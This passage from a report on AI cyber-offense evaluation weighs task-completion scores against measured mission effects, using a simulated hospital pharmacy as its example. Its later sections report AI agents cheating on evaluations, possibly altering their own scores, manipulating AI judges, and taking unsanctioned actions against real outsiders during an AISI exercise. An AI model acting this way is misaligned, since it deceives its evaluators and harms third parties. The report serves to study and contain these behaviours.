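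The next step is to find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, money or skill. Suppose an attack costs $60,000, of which $50,000 is spent on finding an unknown flaw. An AI model that makes everything else free saves the attacker $10,000, while one that only makes finding the flaw 90% cheaper saves $45,000. A score averaged over all the stages might still rank the first model higher.

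Rodriguez and colleagues wanted tests to measure how long the AI takes compared with a human, how much expertise an attacker still needs, and how easily the AI could repeat the task on other targets. Their published results were success rates on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges that tested avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% of those that tested exploiting flaws.

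That breakdown helps defenders more than a total of 11 would, because it suggests which defenses AI might weaken first. But a success rate doesn't measure how much money AI saves an attacker. A model that solves 40% of challenges could save a lot, or nothing if a person has to check every attempt. AISI's figures for Zero Energy are closer to what the framework requires because they include the hours and dollars per success, but AISI would also need to know what a human team would charge for the same job.

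The tests also covered only part of the last stage, in which attackers pursue their final goal. The techniques listed for that stage all copy data out of a network. None stops a service or damages equipment, so the framework provides little information about mission effects other than theft.

SaferAI's approach is more ambitious because it estimates harm, but it needs many more guesses. For example, cheaper attacks might attract more criminals, and Murray and colleagues have to estimate how many. Rodriguez and colleagues only need to report how much cheaper attacks become.

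### What developers' thresholds measure

AI developers' safety policies set thresholds, levels of ability or risk at which the developer promises extra precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects several that include numbers:

- Magic's 2024 policy referred to a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks.
- Meta's 2025 framework referred to flaws that human expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find.
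- An early OpenAI framework, from 2023, proposed treating an AI model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure.
- xAI's 2025 policy referred to events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, including cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

Only xAI's number measures harm. Magic's and OpenAI's measure savings for the attacker, and Meta's measures the difficulty of a task. Evaluators could test Meta's number fairly directly by giving an AI model a piece of software whose flaws took experts a month to find, but they could not test xAI's this way.

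OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which Astra met in 2026, is likewise based on ability and sets no minimum for disruption, which makes it easier to test. Irregular's scores for network attacks and evasion are evidence of whether an AI model can break into hardened systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how a break-in would affect the people who depend on those systems.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind uses test results to choose safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework, then judges whether those safeguards are strong enough by considering how likely misuse is and what its consequences would be. Their published scores measure only ability, so estimating the consequences requires other evidence.

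According to a research report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. An AI agent that took over a simulated utility would have completed only one part of such an attack. The attackers would also have to reach many utilities and keep their engineers from restoring power for days.

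A threshold based on harm can also be flawed, because it may miss large losses that are spread over many attacks. In SaferAI's simulation, ransomware attacks on small firms could together cost more than $1 billion in a bad year. No single attack would come close to meeting xAI's definition of a catastrophic event, though the total would exceed the dollar figure in that definition.

Financial authorities use task scores in a similar way. For example, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin on AI and financial stability cites AISI's flag-capturing results. The scores give banks good reason to look for weaknesses, but they don't show which payments an attack would stop or for how long.

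### How much rests on data

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of ransomware groups mostly from assumptions. They assumed that about 700 criminals or groups rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are skilled groups of ten. Of those 200, they assumed that 40% attack firms of the right size, and that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data. Finally, they applied Sophos's finding that 29% of attacks begin with a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

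The estimate of the number of attempts is partly circular. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 a year from three estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished risk model is 6.4%. Using that rate would raise them to roughly 550 and 625, both above the 500 that Murray and colleagues treat as the top of the plausible range.

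They checked the result against outside data. If every criminal in the business earned as much as those in the scenario, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the estimated harm, and it can't confirm the estimates of what AI adds.

Insurance claims might eventually provide a better check. For now, Allianz finds that confirmed AI losses of all kinds remain fairly low but are often underreported and hard to attribute (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Most insurers aren't set up to track them. A firm that loses its files to ransomware may never learn whether the criminals used AI.

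A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about SaferAI's work, argues that evaluators would get better estimates without the risk model, by telling experts what an AI model can do and asking them directly for the expected annual harm. Multiplying many guesses can magnify errors. If experts overestimate the probability of each of the nine steps by a tenth, the chance of success comes out 2.4 times too high.

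Murray and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is an advantage. Two experts who answer "$100 million" and "$1 billion" may not know why they differ until they learn that one expects 10 groups of attackers and the other expects 100. Evaluators could ask for the total first and the parts afterward, then have the experts explain any large difference.

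### When an AI model solves every task

The risk model gives the same estimated loss for any two AI models that reach the top of the benchmarks, even if one barely solves the hardest task and the other solves it in a minute. Both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have since gone from failing AISI's ranges to completing them. The right-hand column of the table is therefore probably a better guide to current AI models than the middle one, though its estimates may be too low for the strongest.

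The commenter on LessWrong similarly says that Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores seem a poor guide to its possible impact. Experts could learn more from a record of what it did on a realistic network.

Switching to a harder benchmark would help for a while, but the experts would have to redo their estimates for the new tasks. If the estimated harm then doubled, it might be because AI had improved, because the new tasks seemed more alarming, or because different experts took part. Repeating some of the old questions would help to separate these explanations.

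### What a range could measure instead

Tests of mission effect could replace some of the guesses, starting with the damage per attack. Evaluators could build a cyber range simulating a small manufacturer, with people processing its orders, and let an AI agent deploy ransomware there. They would record how many orders the firm lost and how long the staff took to recover. These measurements would be better evidence about downtime than a manager's memory of last year's attack, but only for firms like the simulated one.

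The same test could show whether the firm's backups work, because the staff would try to restore the files on the range. Murray and colleagues instead estimate an 80% chance that the final step succeeds, based partly on a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery.

It could also measure harm that the risk model leaves out. In the model, an attack causes harm only if it completes every step, so the other 1,872 of the 2,000 annual attempts cost their victims nothing. But a firm might shut down its network for a day to remove an intruder who never encrypted a file. If failed attempts cost $10,000 each on average, they would add almost $19 million, or 18%, to the baseline estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that partial success can affect recovery costs, but their risk models don't include it.

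The simulated experts expected AI to raise an attack's chance of success by about 70% but the harm per successful attack by only about 12%. The most useful test might be to run AI agents and human teams against the same simulated firm and compare the work lost per successful attack. If the AI agents found and deleted backups much more reliably than the human teams, the 12% estimate would be too low.

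But a cyber range can't show how many criminals will attack, how often they will try or whether a victim will pay. In the baseline, the plausible number of groups varies by a factor of 40, but the recovery cost by only a factor of five, from $300,000 to $1.5 million. Measuring the recovery cost perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty in this estimate. Each factor's share of the uncertainty may differ for other attacks, since Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed about equally across their nine scenarios. For a rare attack on a power company, where there are few past losses to survey, measuring an outage could be much more informative.

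## What decision-makers did with each kind of finding

Testing for mission effect costs far more than counting flags, which makes sense only if it leads to better decisions. So far, the evidence that it does is weak. In 2026, Anthropic held back an AI model because of the tasks it could complete, and the UK government used task scores to urge organizations to act. In the US defense department, findings about threats to missions led to a new requirement, but some weapon systems kept flaws that testers had reported.

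### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic's evidence came from real software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It had also combined several flaws into longer attacks.

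These are completed tasks, although they are harder and more realistic than most capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic had little need to measure how much work an attack would stop, because flaws in every major browser put many organizations at risk.

Withholding the model required only evidence of what it could do, but Anthropic also had to decide who should get it. It chose a few major technology companies for Project Glasswing, its effort to secure critical software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access, meaning that defenders can use an ability before likely attackers do. Choosing those defenders takes some knowledge of consequences. A model might write equally good exploits for a web browser and a chess game, but the browser's makers should get help first because far more people rely on their software.

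Some people in the field disagreed with the restriction. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought keeping models for internal use was risky and encouraged Anthropic to release this one, even if it refused too many cyber requests. He argued that a developer learns much more about a model by releasing it.

Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models after safety tests. But security specialists were calmer by May 20, and some thought the wider response was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Early users had found that people still needed to direct such models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

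### Epoch AI checks the claim

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence for each claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI confirmed a large gain in exploiting flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). All the benchmarks in the index score models by tasks completed. For SCONE-bench, Epoch AI used the share of contracts that a model exploited rather than the amount it stole.

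According to Epoch AI, some observers had thought the two models equally capable because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Anyone who relied on those comparisons in April would have underestimated the model Anthropic was holding back.

The evidence on finding flaws comes from real software. Across 21 notable organizations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organizations were probably searching much harder as well as using a better model. For example, a company that spent $10,000 a month on AI searches and found ten flaws might spend $30,000 with a new model and find thirty. The count would triple, but each flaw would still cost $1,000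 to find.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard case because other tools had already helped remove the easier flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers.

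If AI has mainly become better at exploiting known flaws, defenders can protect themselves by installing updates faster. If it has mainly become better at finding unknown flaws, there is no update to install yet, so defenders need other ways to contain an attack and keep working.

Epoch AI concluded that if these abilities were made widely available, successful attacks would probably increase a lot unless patching became much faster. This supports Anthropic's caution, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Skeptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploiting flaws.

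The restriction may also have gained little time. In late June, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI and cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

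### The UK's advice after AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own scores for Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced the restriction, and advised organizations to take basic measures such as security updates, access controls and logging. UK ministers then wrote an open letter to business leaders. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* links the letter to AISI's finding that AI cyber abilities were improving faster than before. Yet the UK government recommended the same measures against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

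The Zero Energy results in December prompted a stronger response. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day, stating that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The technology site KBY Technologies describes the advice in detail in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date and says organizations may need to review risks they previously accepted.

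Suppose a manufacturer decided in 2024 not to replace an old file server because a skilled team would have needed several weeks to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy so cheaply that the manufacturer can no longer assume such an attack is too expensive to be likely. But the test doesn't show what the manufacturer would lose if an attacker took over the server. Accepting the risk again may be sensible if the server holds old newsletters, but the manufacturer should probably replace it soon if it holds the drawings that the factory works from. The NCSC can give every organization the same warning about attackers, but each has to judge the consequences of an attack for itself.

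The NCSC acknowledges that much of its advice is familiar. It tells organizations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, replace or remove internet-facing systems they can't maintain, and keep tested backups. The main change is that it wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, not days. The agency expects freely downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

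Following this advice can also disrupt work. An old server that takes a clinic's bookings may be impossible to patch, but patients can't book online if the clinic unplugs it. The clinic's managers have to compare a certain, immediate loss with a possible larger one, and it would help to know how well the staff can handle bookings by telephone.

The NCSC warned against reading the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall below government security standards, but that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

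According to Constantin, AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model about two weeks earlier. Both companies had strong evidence of their models' ability, but Anthropic limited access to selected organizations while OpenAI launched its model. Task scores evidently aren't enough to decide how much access to allow, which also depends on how well a developer's safeguards work.

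It is too early to know whether the NCSC's December advice has prevented any harm. In early November, vendors were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), so the emphasis on basic precautions looks sensible.

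### A new requirement for weapon systems

In 2015, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Joint Staff, the military's central planning staff, to develop a cybersecurity requirement for new systems. *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems* (Pitcher and Andress, 2021) traces the order to a briefing by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's annual report had highlighted several weapon systems with known high-risk flaws that engineers should have fixed before operational testing. Testers were finding the same "dirty dozen" flaws every year in almost every system, and repairs had become hard and costly because nobody had dealt with the flaws early.

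Although DOT&E's rules already required testers to record effects on missions, those effects may not have led to the Deputy Secretary's decision. The account of the briefing describes recurring flaws and the cost of fixing them, not lost cargo loads or radar tracks. The Deputy Secretary may have acted because the same problems kept returning, which a list of technical flaws would have shown just as well.

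Pitcher and Andress suggest that the flaws persisted because older systems had only one firm cyber requirement, an official authorization to operate. They argue that a system that meets 90% of the security rules is not necessarily more likely to survive an attack than one that meets 70%, because some rules address greater risks to the mission than others. A ship that meets 90% of the rules may still lack a backup for its only navigation computer, so a compliance percentage has much the same weakness as a step count.

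The Joint Staff added a Cyber Survivability Endorsement to an existing requirement that systems survive attack, rather than creating a separate cybersecurity requirement. Planners choose the most important of ten attributes, which cover preventing an attack, limiting its effects, recovering from it and adapting to new threats. They also consider the type of mission, the expected adversary, how much the system depends on computers, and the impact if an attacker compromises it.

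This arrangement lets program managers weigh cyber protection against cost, schedule and other kinds of performance. A manager might accept slower recovery from an attack in order to deliver a radar a year earlier. That could be the right choice, but only if the manager knows how the slower recovery would affect the mission.

The requirement did less for systems already in service. Six years after the order, Pitcher and Andress still described the authorization to operate as the only firm cyber requirement for older systems. They also complained that the department had updated about 20 of its instructions in 2020 without meaningful coordination. DOT&E still failed some systems in fiscal year 2025, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Some of those systems may have started before the requirement existed, and nobody knows how they would have fared without it, so these results don't show that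 the requirement failed.

### Flaws that testers found twice

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that nearly all the major weapon programs that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had mission-critical cyber flaws. In one test, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, disrupted the system and watched how the operators responded. Operators in some tests could not respond effectively.

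Programs didn't always fix these flaws after testers found them. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control. Program officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error.

Some delays had better reasons. Staff on one program were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours would be hard to follow in such a program. A faulty update to an aircraft could be catastrophic, so a manager might reasonably leave a flaw in place until engineers are sure the repair is safe.

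The Intercept (2018) reports that some officials also rejected the tests as unrealistic because the simulated attackers had too much inside information. The National Security Agency called that objection itself unrealistic, and a real adversary may have studied the system for months. Chitikila's 2019 presentation, *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, listed discounting results, pointing to existing security controls and not understanding the threat among the challenges the department had to overcome.

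Measuring mission effects would not remove this objection and might give officials more to dispute. If testers use a white card to grant an attacker access and the mission then fails, a skeptical manager can always reply that no real attacker would have gotten in. To answer that, testers need separate evidence of how hard it is to get in, which task scores provide.

One test official told GAO that the time needed to break in is not a useful measure, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on the attack. This criticism is fair when a foreign intelligence service is attacking a weapon system. It applies less to an AI agent that criminals might run against thousands of small companies, because faster and cheaper attacks would let them attack more companies.

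Cyber requirements probably influenced whether program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments. Before about 2014, they did so because their systems had no cyber requirements to meet. Assessments became more common in later years, though DOT&E's 2014 testing rules may explain part of that increase, and more tests don't necessarily lead to more repairs.

### Comparing unlike decisions

Anthropic's quick restriction and the defense department's slow repairs might suggest that task scores are better at getting people to act. But the people involved had very different powers and faced different costs:

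| Decision | Who had to act | What they controlled | Main cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Access to its own model | Less revenue and less feedback from users |
| Reassess risks after Zero Energy | Each organization | Its own network | Staff time and disrupted services |
| Add a survivability requirement | Senior defense officials | Rules for buying new systems | More expensive designs later |
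| Fix known flaws in a weapon | The program office and its contractors | A system already designed | Redesign, retesting and delay |

Anthropic could restrict access to its model on its own, whereas a program office that wants to repair a weapon may need a contractor, a new test and a ship in port. This could explain why Anthropic acted faster, even if both had received the same kind of report.

The episodes also mix the two styles of reporting. GAO's examples include mission-critical flaws and confused operators, but also the time to gain access and the number of flaws fixed, which resemble the results of an AI evaluation. GAO gives no figure for how much of any mission an attack prevented. Anthropic relied on more than a benchmark score, since it had found flaws in software that people use every day.

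Whether people acted on a finding is a poor test of it. Anthropic acted on its claim about finding flaws, but the claim remained uncertain. A program office failed to repair flaws that the next team then exploited. A better test would compare the harm each decision prevented with its cost, but none of these episodes has both figures.

To compare the reports more fairly, researchers could run one AI intrusion against a simulated hospital and measure how many treatments the hospital loses. They would then randomly assign managers from real hospitals to three groups. One group would read that the agent completed 12 of 32 steps and took over four machines. Another would read that the pharmacy stopped for five hours and the hospital postponed 30 operations. The third would read both accounts.

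Each manager would then spend the same imaginary budget on repairs and backup procedures of their choice. The researchers could repeat the intrusion with each manager's choices in place and count the treatments saved. This would measure the quality of the decisions, not just how alarmed the managers felt. If the managers who read about the pharmacy spent the whole budget on it and left open an easy route to the operating theaters, the mission-based account would have led them to a worse decision.

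## What mission-based scoring of AI intrusions would require

An experiment on hospital managers' decisions would need a simulated hospital that treats fewer patients when an AI agent breaks in. Existing tests contain parts of such a hospital, but none of these contains the whole:

| Test | Who attacks | Does a mission run during the attack? | People at work | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | An AI agent that has to break in | No | None | 12 runs by the strongest model |
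| SCONE-bench | An AI agent | Partly, since the contracts hold and exchange money | None | 8 attempts per contract |
| Adversarial assessment | A human red team | Yes | Operators and defenders | Little, because people remember |
| Cyber Table Top | Experts who describe attacks | Only in discussion | Operators and engineers, who talk it through | None |
| The Army's truck | Researchers who start the malware themselves | Yes, in simulation | None | 7,200 runs |

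To score an AI intrusion by its effect on a mission, testers would have to put Zero Energy's attacker into something like an adversarial assessment and still repeat the test often enough to trust the result.

### A pharmacy that can fail

Take an imaginary hospital pharmacy that normally fills 50 prescriptions an hour. The test environment would need:

- a pharmacy that keeps filling prescriptions during the attack, with counts from comparable days without one
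- working links between the computers and the work, so that losing the stock database really does make medicines harder to find
- pharmacists, technicians and defenders, or substitutes that testers have compared with real ones
- the fallbacks of a real pharmacy, such as paper forms and spare stock, and enough time to watch it recover
- a written record of how it differs from a real pharmacy, like the one the Navy requires for its laboratories

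Before any attack, testers can switch off one server at a time to check how the mission depends on each. If the test pharmacy works just as fast without its label server, the staff may have a good workaround, or the designers may have forgotten to make anything depend on that server. An attack on the server would look harmless in both cases, but testers would learn something about real pharmacies only if the staff had a workaround.

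Because staff remember earlier attacks, testers could replace them with software, but would then have to show that the software behaves enough like people. For example, they could give 20 real pharmacists the same false dosage, record how many question it and how quickly, and adjust the software to match.

A language model could play a pharmacist more flexibly than a fixed program, but it might react differently each time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, when testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission examined AI agents together. Some of their source material used a language model to imitate the agents' tools, but its outputs varied, so they wrote the tools by hand to keep the tests consistent.

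The environment also has to record harm caused by the defense. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents each defended a machine and attacked the other team's for 15 minutes. Of the 46 teams, 54.3% repaired at least one flaw, but only 23.9% did so while keeping their service fully available, and only 15.2% did both and kept the enemy out. More than half of the teams that repaired something therefore had an interruption in service, so the repair count overstates how well the defense worked for the people using those services.

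Balassone and colleagues told their agents not to flood services or destroy systems, a sensible rule on a commercial platform. A mission-based test would have to allow such actions inside the range, because they are common ways to stop an organization's work. Testers would also have to state the agent's goal, because it determines whether the test measures incidental harm or sabotage. An agent told to take control of the hospital's network may never touch the pharmacy, while one told to stop prescriptions will look for it.

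Finally, the agent must not be able to alter its own score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent at the pharmacy might find it easier to change the prescription count than to stop the prescriptions. Testers could use a system with no connection to the range to count the medicines that reach simulated patients. This separate count would also show the real mission effect if staff relied on the false count and ordered too little stock.

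### Who should judge the damage

A program can measure some effects without a judge, for example by counting prescriptions. But 20 late prescriptions for vitamins matter less than one late dose of a drug that a patient needs within the hour, and it takes a pharmacist to identify which late prescriptions were urgent.

The people who run the attack shouldn't rate its effects. Partly for this reason, the Navy gives the mission side a say in the rating. AI tests also involve commercial interests, since a developer might prefer a low rating for its model and a company that sells defenses might prefer a high one. Raters could work without knowing whether the attacker was a person or an AI, or which model it was.

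Several raters should also judge each run separately before they discuss it. In the exercise Seah and colleagues describe, human annotators could consult the AI judges' assessments, which probably saved time but may also have made the annotators agree with the AI judges more often. If three pharmacists rate an attack 2, 2 and 5, evaluators should publish all three ratings and find out what worried the third pharmacist.

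Evaluators should mark each result as measured or estimated, and give a range for each estimate. If they use a white card, they should record what they granted the agent and how often it achieved the same thing without help.

Suppose the agent breaks into the pharmacy's network in 5 of 20 runs, or 25%. In a second set of runs, testers grant it access, and the pharmacy loses 40% of its prescriptions on average. Multiplying 25% by 40% gives an expected loss of 10% of prescriptions per attempted attack. This assumes that an agent that had to break in would do as much damage as one that started inside, although the break-in might have alerted the defenders. It also assumes that the 15 failed attempts did no damage. Evaluators should therefore publish the 25% and the 40% as well as the 10%.

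### How the US military tests its own cyber weapons

The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), or Instruction 3600.03, sets rules for testing the tools US forces use to attack or explore other networks. The rules took effect on July 15 and cover code that uses decision logic, including AI-enabled logic, to cause an attack effect.

The mission in these rules is the attacker's, so a tool that shuts down an enemy's radar has succeeded. In an adversarial assessment, the same shutdown would count as a failure to protect the mission. Testers of AI intrusions can still borrow from the rules, because both kinds of test measure what an attack does beyond getting in.

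The Department of War lists more than 20 test considerations. The right-hand column applies some of them to an AI agent at the pharmacy:

| Consideration | What it covers | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Unintended harm to systems, people or organizations other than the target | Did the attack also stop the hospital's laboratory? |
| Detectability | Whether others can notice or identify the tool | How long did the agent work before anyone noticed? |
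| Attribution | How far the tool and its data reveal who is behind it | Could investigators tell who had launched the agent? |
| Co-optability | Whether someone could take over or reuse the tool without permission, and with how much effort | Could another criminal copy the programs the agent left behind? |
| Mission environment | The conditions in which the tool has to work, including opposition | Did the attack still work on a busy day with defenders on duty? |

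The department also wants testers to evaluate a tool's performance across an end-to-end mission, which means following the tool, and the others that help it reach its target, from development to use in realistic conditions. A program that can stop a radar in a laboratory may be useless if nothing can deliver it to the radar.

Evaluators must be able to work independently and must document the conditions in which a tool would fail. Testers must justify in detail any consideration they leave out as irrelevant, and explain any relevant one they didn't test adequately. AI evaluators could adopt this practice with almost no extra work. For example, a report on Zero Energy would have an entry for collateral damage, which might read "not tested, because the network had no users."

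Before finalizing a test plan, military testers must also look for ways the tool could affect critical infrastructure or nuclear systems, and limit the test accordingly.

However, the rules are hard to apply to AI agents because they exclude unmodified, publicly available software and tactics that may use a target's own functions. Suppose a military unit connects a commercial AI model to its own harness and tells it to stop a factory. The harness probably counts as attack logic, but the model, which chooses what to damage, might fall under the software exclusion. If the agent stopped the factory with the factory's own control software, that step might also be excluded as a tactic.

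The department also keeps its metrics in a separate guidebook, on a website that only authorized people can access. Outsiders can learn that testers must consider collateral damage, but not how testers measure it. The rules cite an edition from August 2024, before AI agents could take over networks like AISI's. AI evaluators would therefore probably need new measures even if they could read the guidebook.

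In an emergency, a commander can waive some, but not all, of the considerations, and the testers still have to complete the missing tests later. A similar rule might suit AI evaluators, who often have little time before a model's release. They could publish task scores first and set a date for the mission results.

### Could an AI do the judging?

Expert judges are expensive, and a long attack produces many records for them to read. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could judge an AI attacker's conduct.

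The attacker was an agent built on GPT-4.1, now an old model. It tried to gain administrator control of part of a five-machine Windows practice network, taking an average of 138 actions per attempt. Human experts helped write a rubric, a set of grading criteria arranged as a tree. The rubric divides broad requirements, such as respecting the agreed limits of the test, into narrower ones until each can be answered with yes or no. One might be whether the agent left a particular machine alone. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, and each broader requirement's score is a weighted average of the scores directly below it.

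The criteria fall into three categories: whether the agent achieved its objectives, whether it worked discreetly, and whether it was thorough and adapted to setbacks. For each criterion, a judge model searched the attack record and returned yes or no.

The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human experts on 85% of its answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. The model cost about $9 per attack record, compared with roughly $94 for an expert, whose time Caldwell and colleagues valued at $120 an hour.

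The best judge was much weaker on discretion, with an F1 score of 0.50, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. Evaluators could therefore use different judges for different kinds of question. Asking the same judge repeatedly would help little, because its answers hardly changed between gradings and it would mostly repeat its mistakes.

Some of those mistakes were basic. Weaker models concluded that the agent had never touched a forbidden account after checking only a handful of actions and leaving more than a hundred unread. Another judge faulted an agent for scanning the network too little when the criterion was to avoid repeated scans. More specific wording fixed some of these problems. The study used only three attack records, all from one model on one task, so its figures are a rough guide at best. Newer models would probably judge better.

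None of the three categories measures effect on the mission. Companies that hire penetration testers want them to stay within agreed limits and avoid outages, so an agent that took over every machine without disturbing anyone could earn full marks. An agent that broke the rules and crashed the pharmacy's database would score badly on conduct, even though it affected the mission much more.

The judge also lacks evidence of the intrusion's effect on the mission. It reads the attacker's instructions, commands and results, which may show that the agent deleted a database but not that a nurse waited two hours for a patient's medicine. Testers could add the pharmacy's logs and staff notes to the record, then ask yes-or-no questions such as "Did anyone dispense a wrong dose because of the altered file?" An AI judge might be particularly useful for finding which of the agent's many commands caused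 a delay, and a pharmacist could then rate how much the delay mattered.

Before relying on such a judge, evaluators should measure how often it disagrees with people. Seah and colleagues calculate a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the human and the AI judge disagree about whether the agent passed or failed. Their headline rate treats partly and fully completed harm as the same failure. For the pharmacy, that would miss important disagreements, because the human and the AI could agree that the mission suffered even if one judged that the pharmacy was delayed by ten minutes and the other that it had closed.

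The attacker may also manipulate the judge. Caldwell and colleagues note that models can often exploit the AI judges evaluating them. A capable agent might leave text in its record to persuade the judge that nothing important had happened. A count of medicines delivered, kept outside the range, is much harder to manipulate.

### When realism puts outsiders at risk

A realistic test can affect people who have nothing to do with it. During AISI's 122-run exercise in July 2026, some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

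AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, and had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents targeted outsiders in pursuit of the task, though nobody had told them to. A mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, but it doesn't explain every case.

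AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1, with the NCSC's help, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations.

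A mission-based test would make containment harder, because a working organization deals with outsiders all day. The pharmacy orders from wholesalers, answers doctors' emails and books couriers. If testers connected the pharmacy to a real wholesaler, an agent could place real orders, so they would have to simulate the wholesaler. This makes the test less realistic but much safer. Seah and colleagues accepted the same compromise when they used simulated tools.

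The pharmacy's staff may be real people, too. An agent might try to deceive them, and testers might want to know whether it would succeed. The staff would have to agree to this in advance and use invented names and accounts, so the agent couldn't find their families or employers.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limiting its permissions, and testing the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or the model's own safeguards. At the pharmacy, the shutdown should cut off the agent but leave the simulated hospital running. Otherwise it would end the mission, and testers couldn't watch the staff recover.

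Monitoring can also change the result. If a monitor blocks the agent's attempt to contact an outside supplier, the pharmacy may lose fewer prescriptions than it would in a real attack. Testers should report what the monitor blocked, and could use a white card to explore what would have happened next.

### Objections to judging AI this way

Because mission effects depend on the target, results from one pharmacy may not transfer to another. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about capability tests. A success proves that the AI system can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far that ability carries over to a different context. Statistical predictions are more reliable for tasks drawn from the same set as the tested ones.

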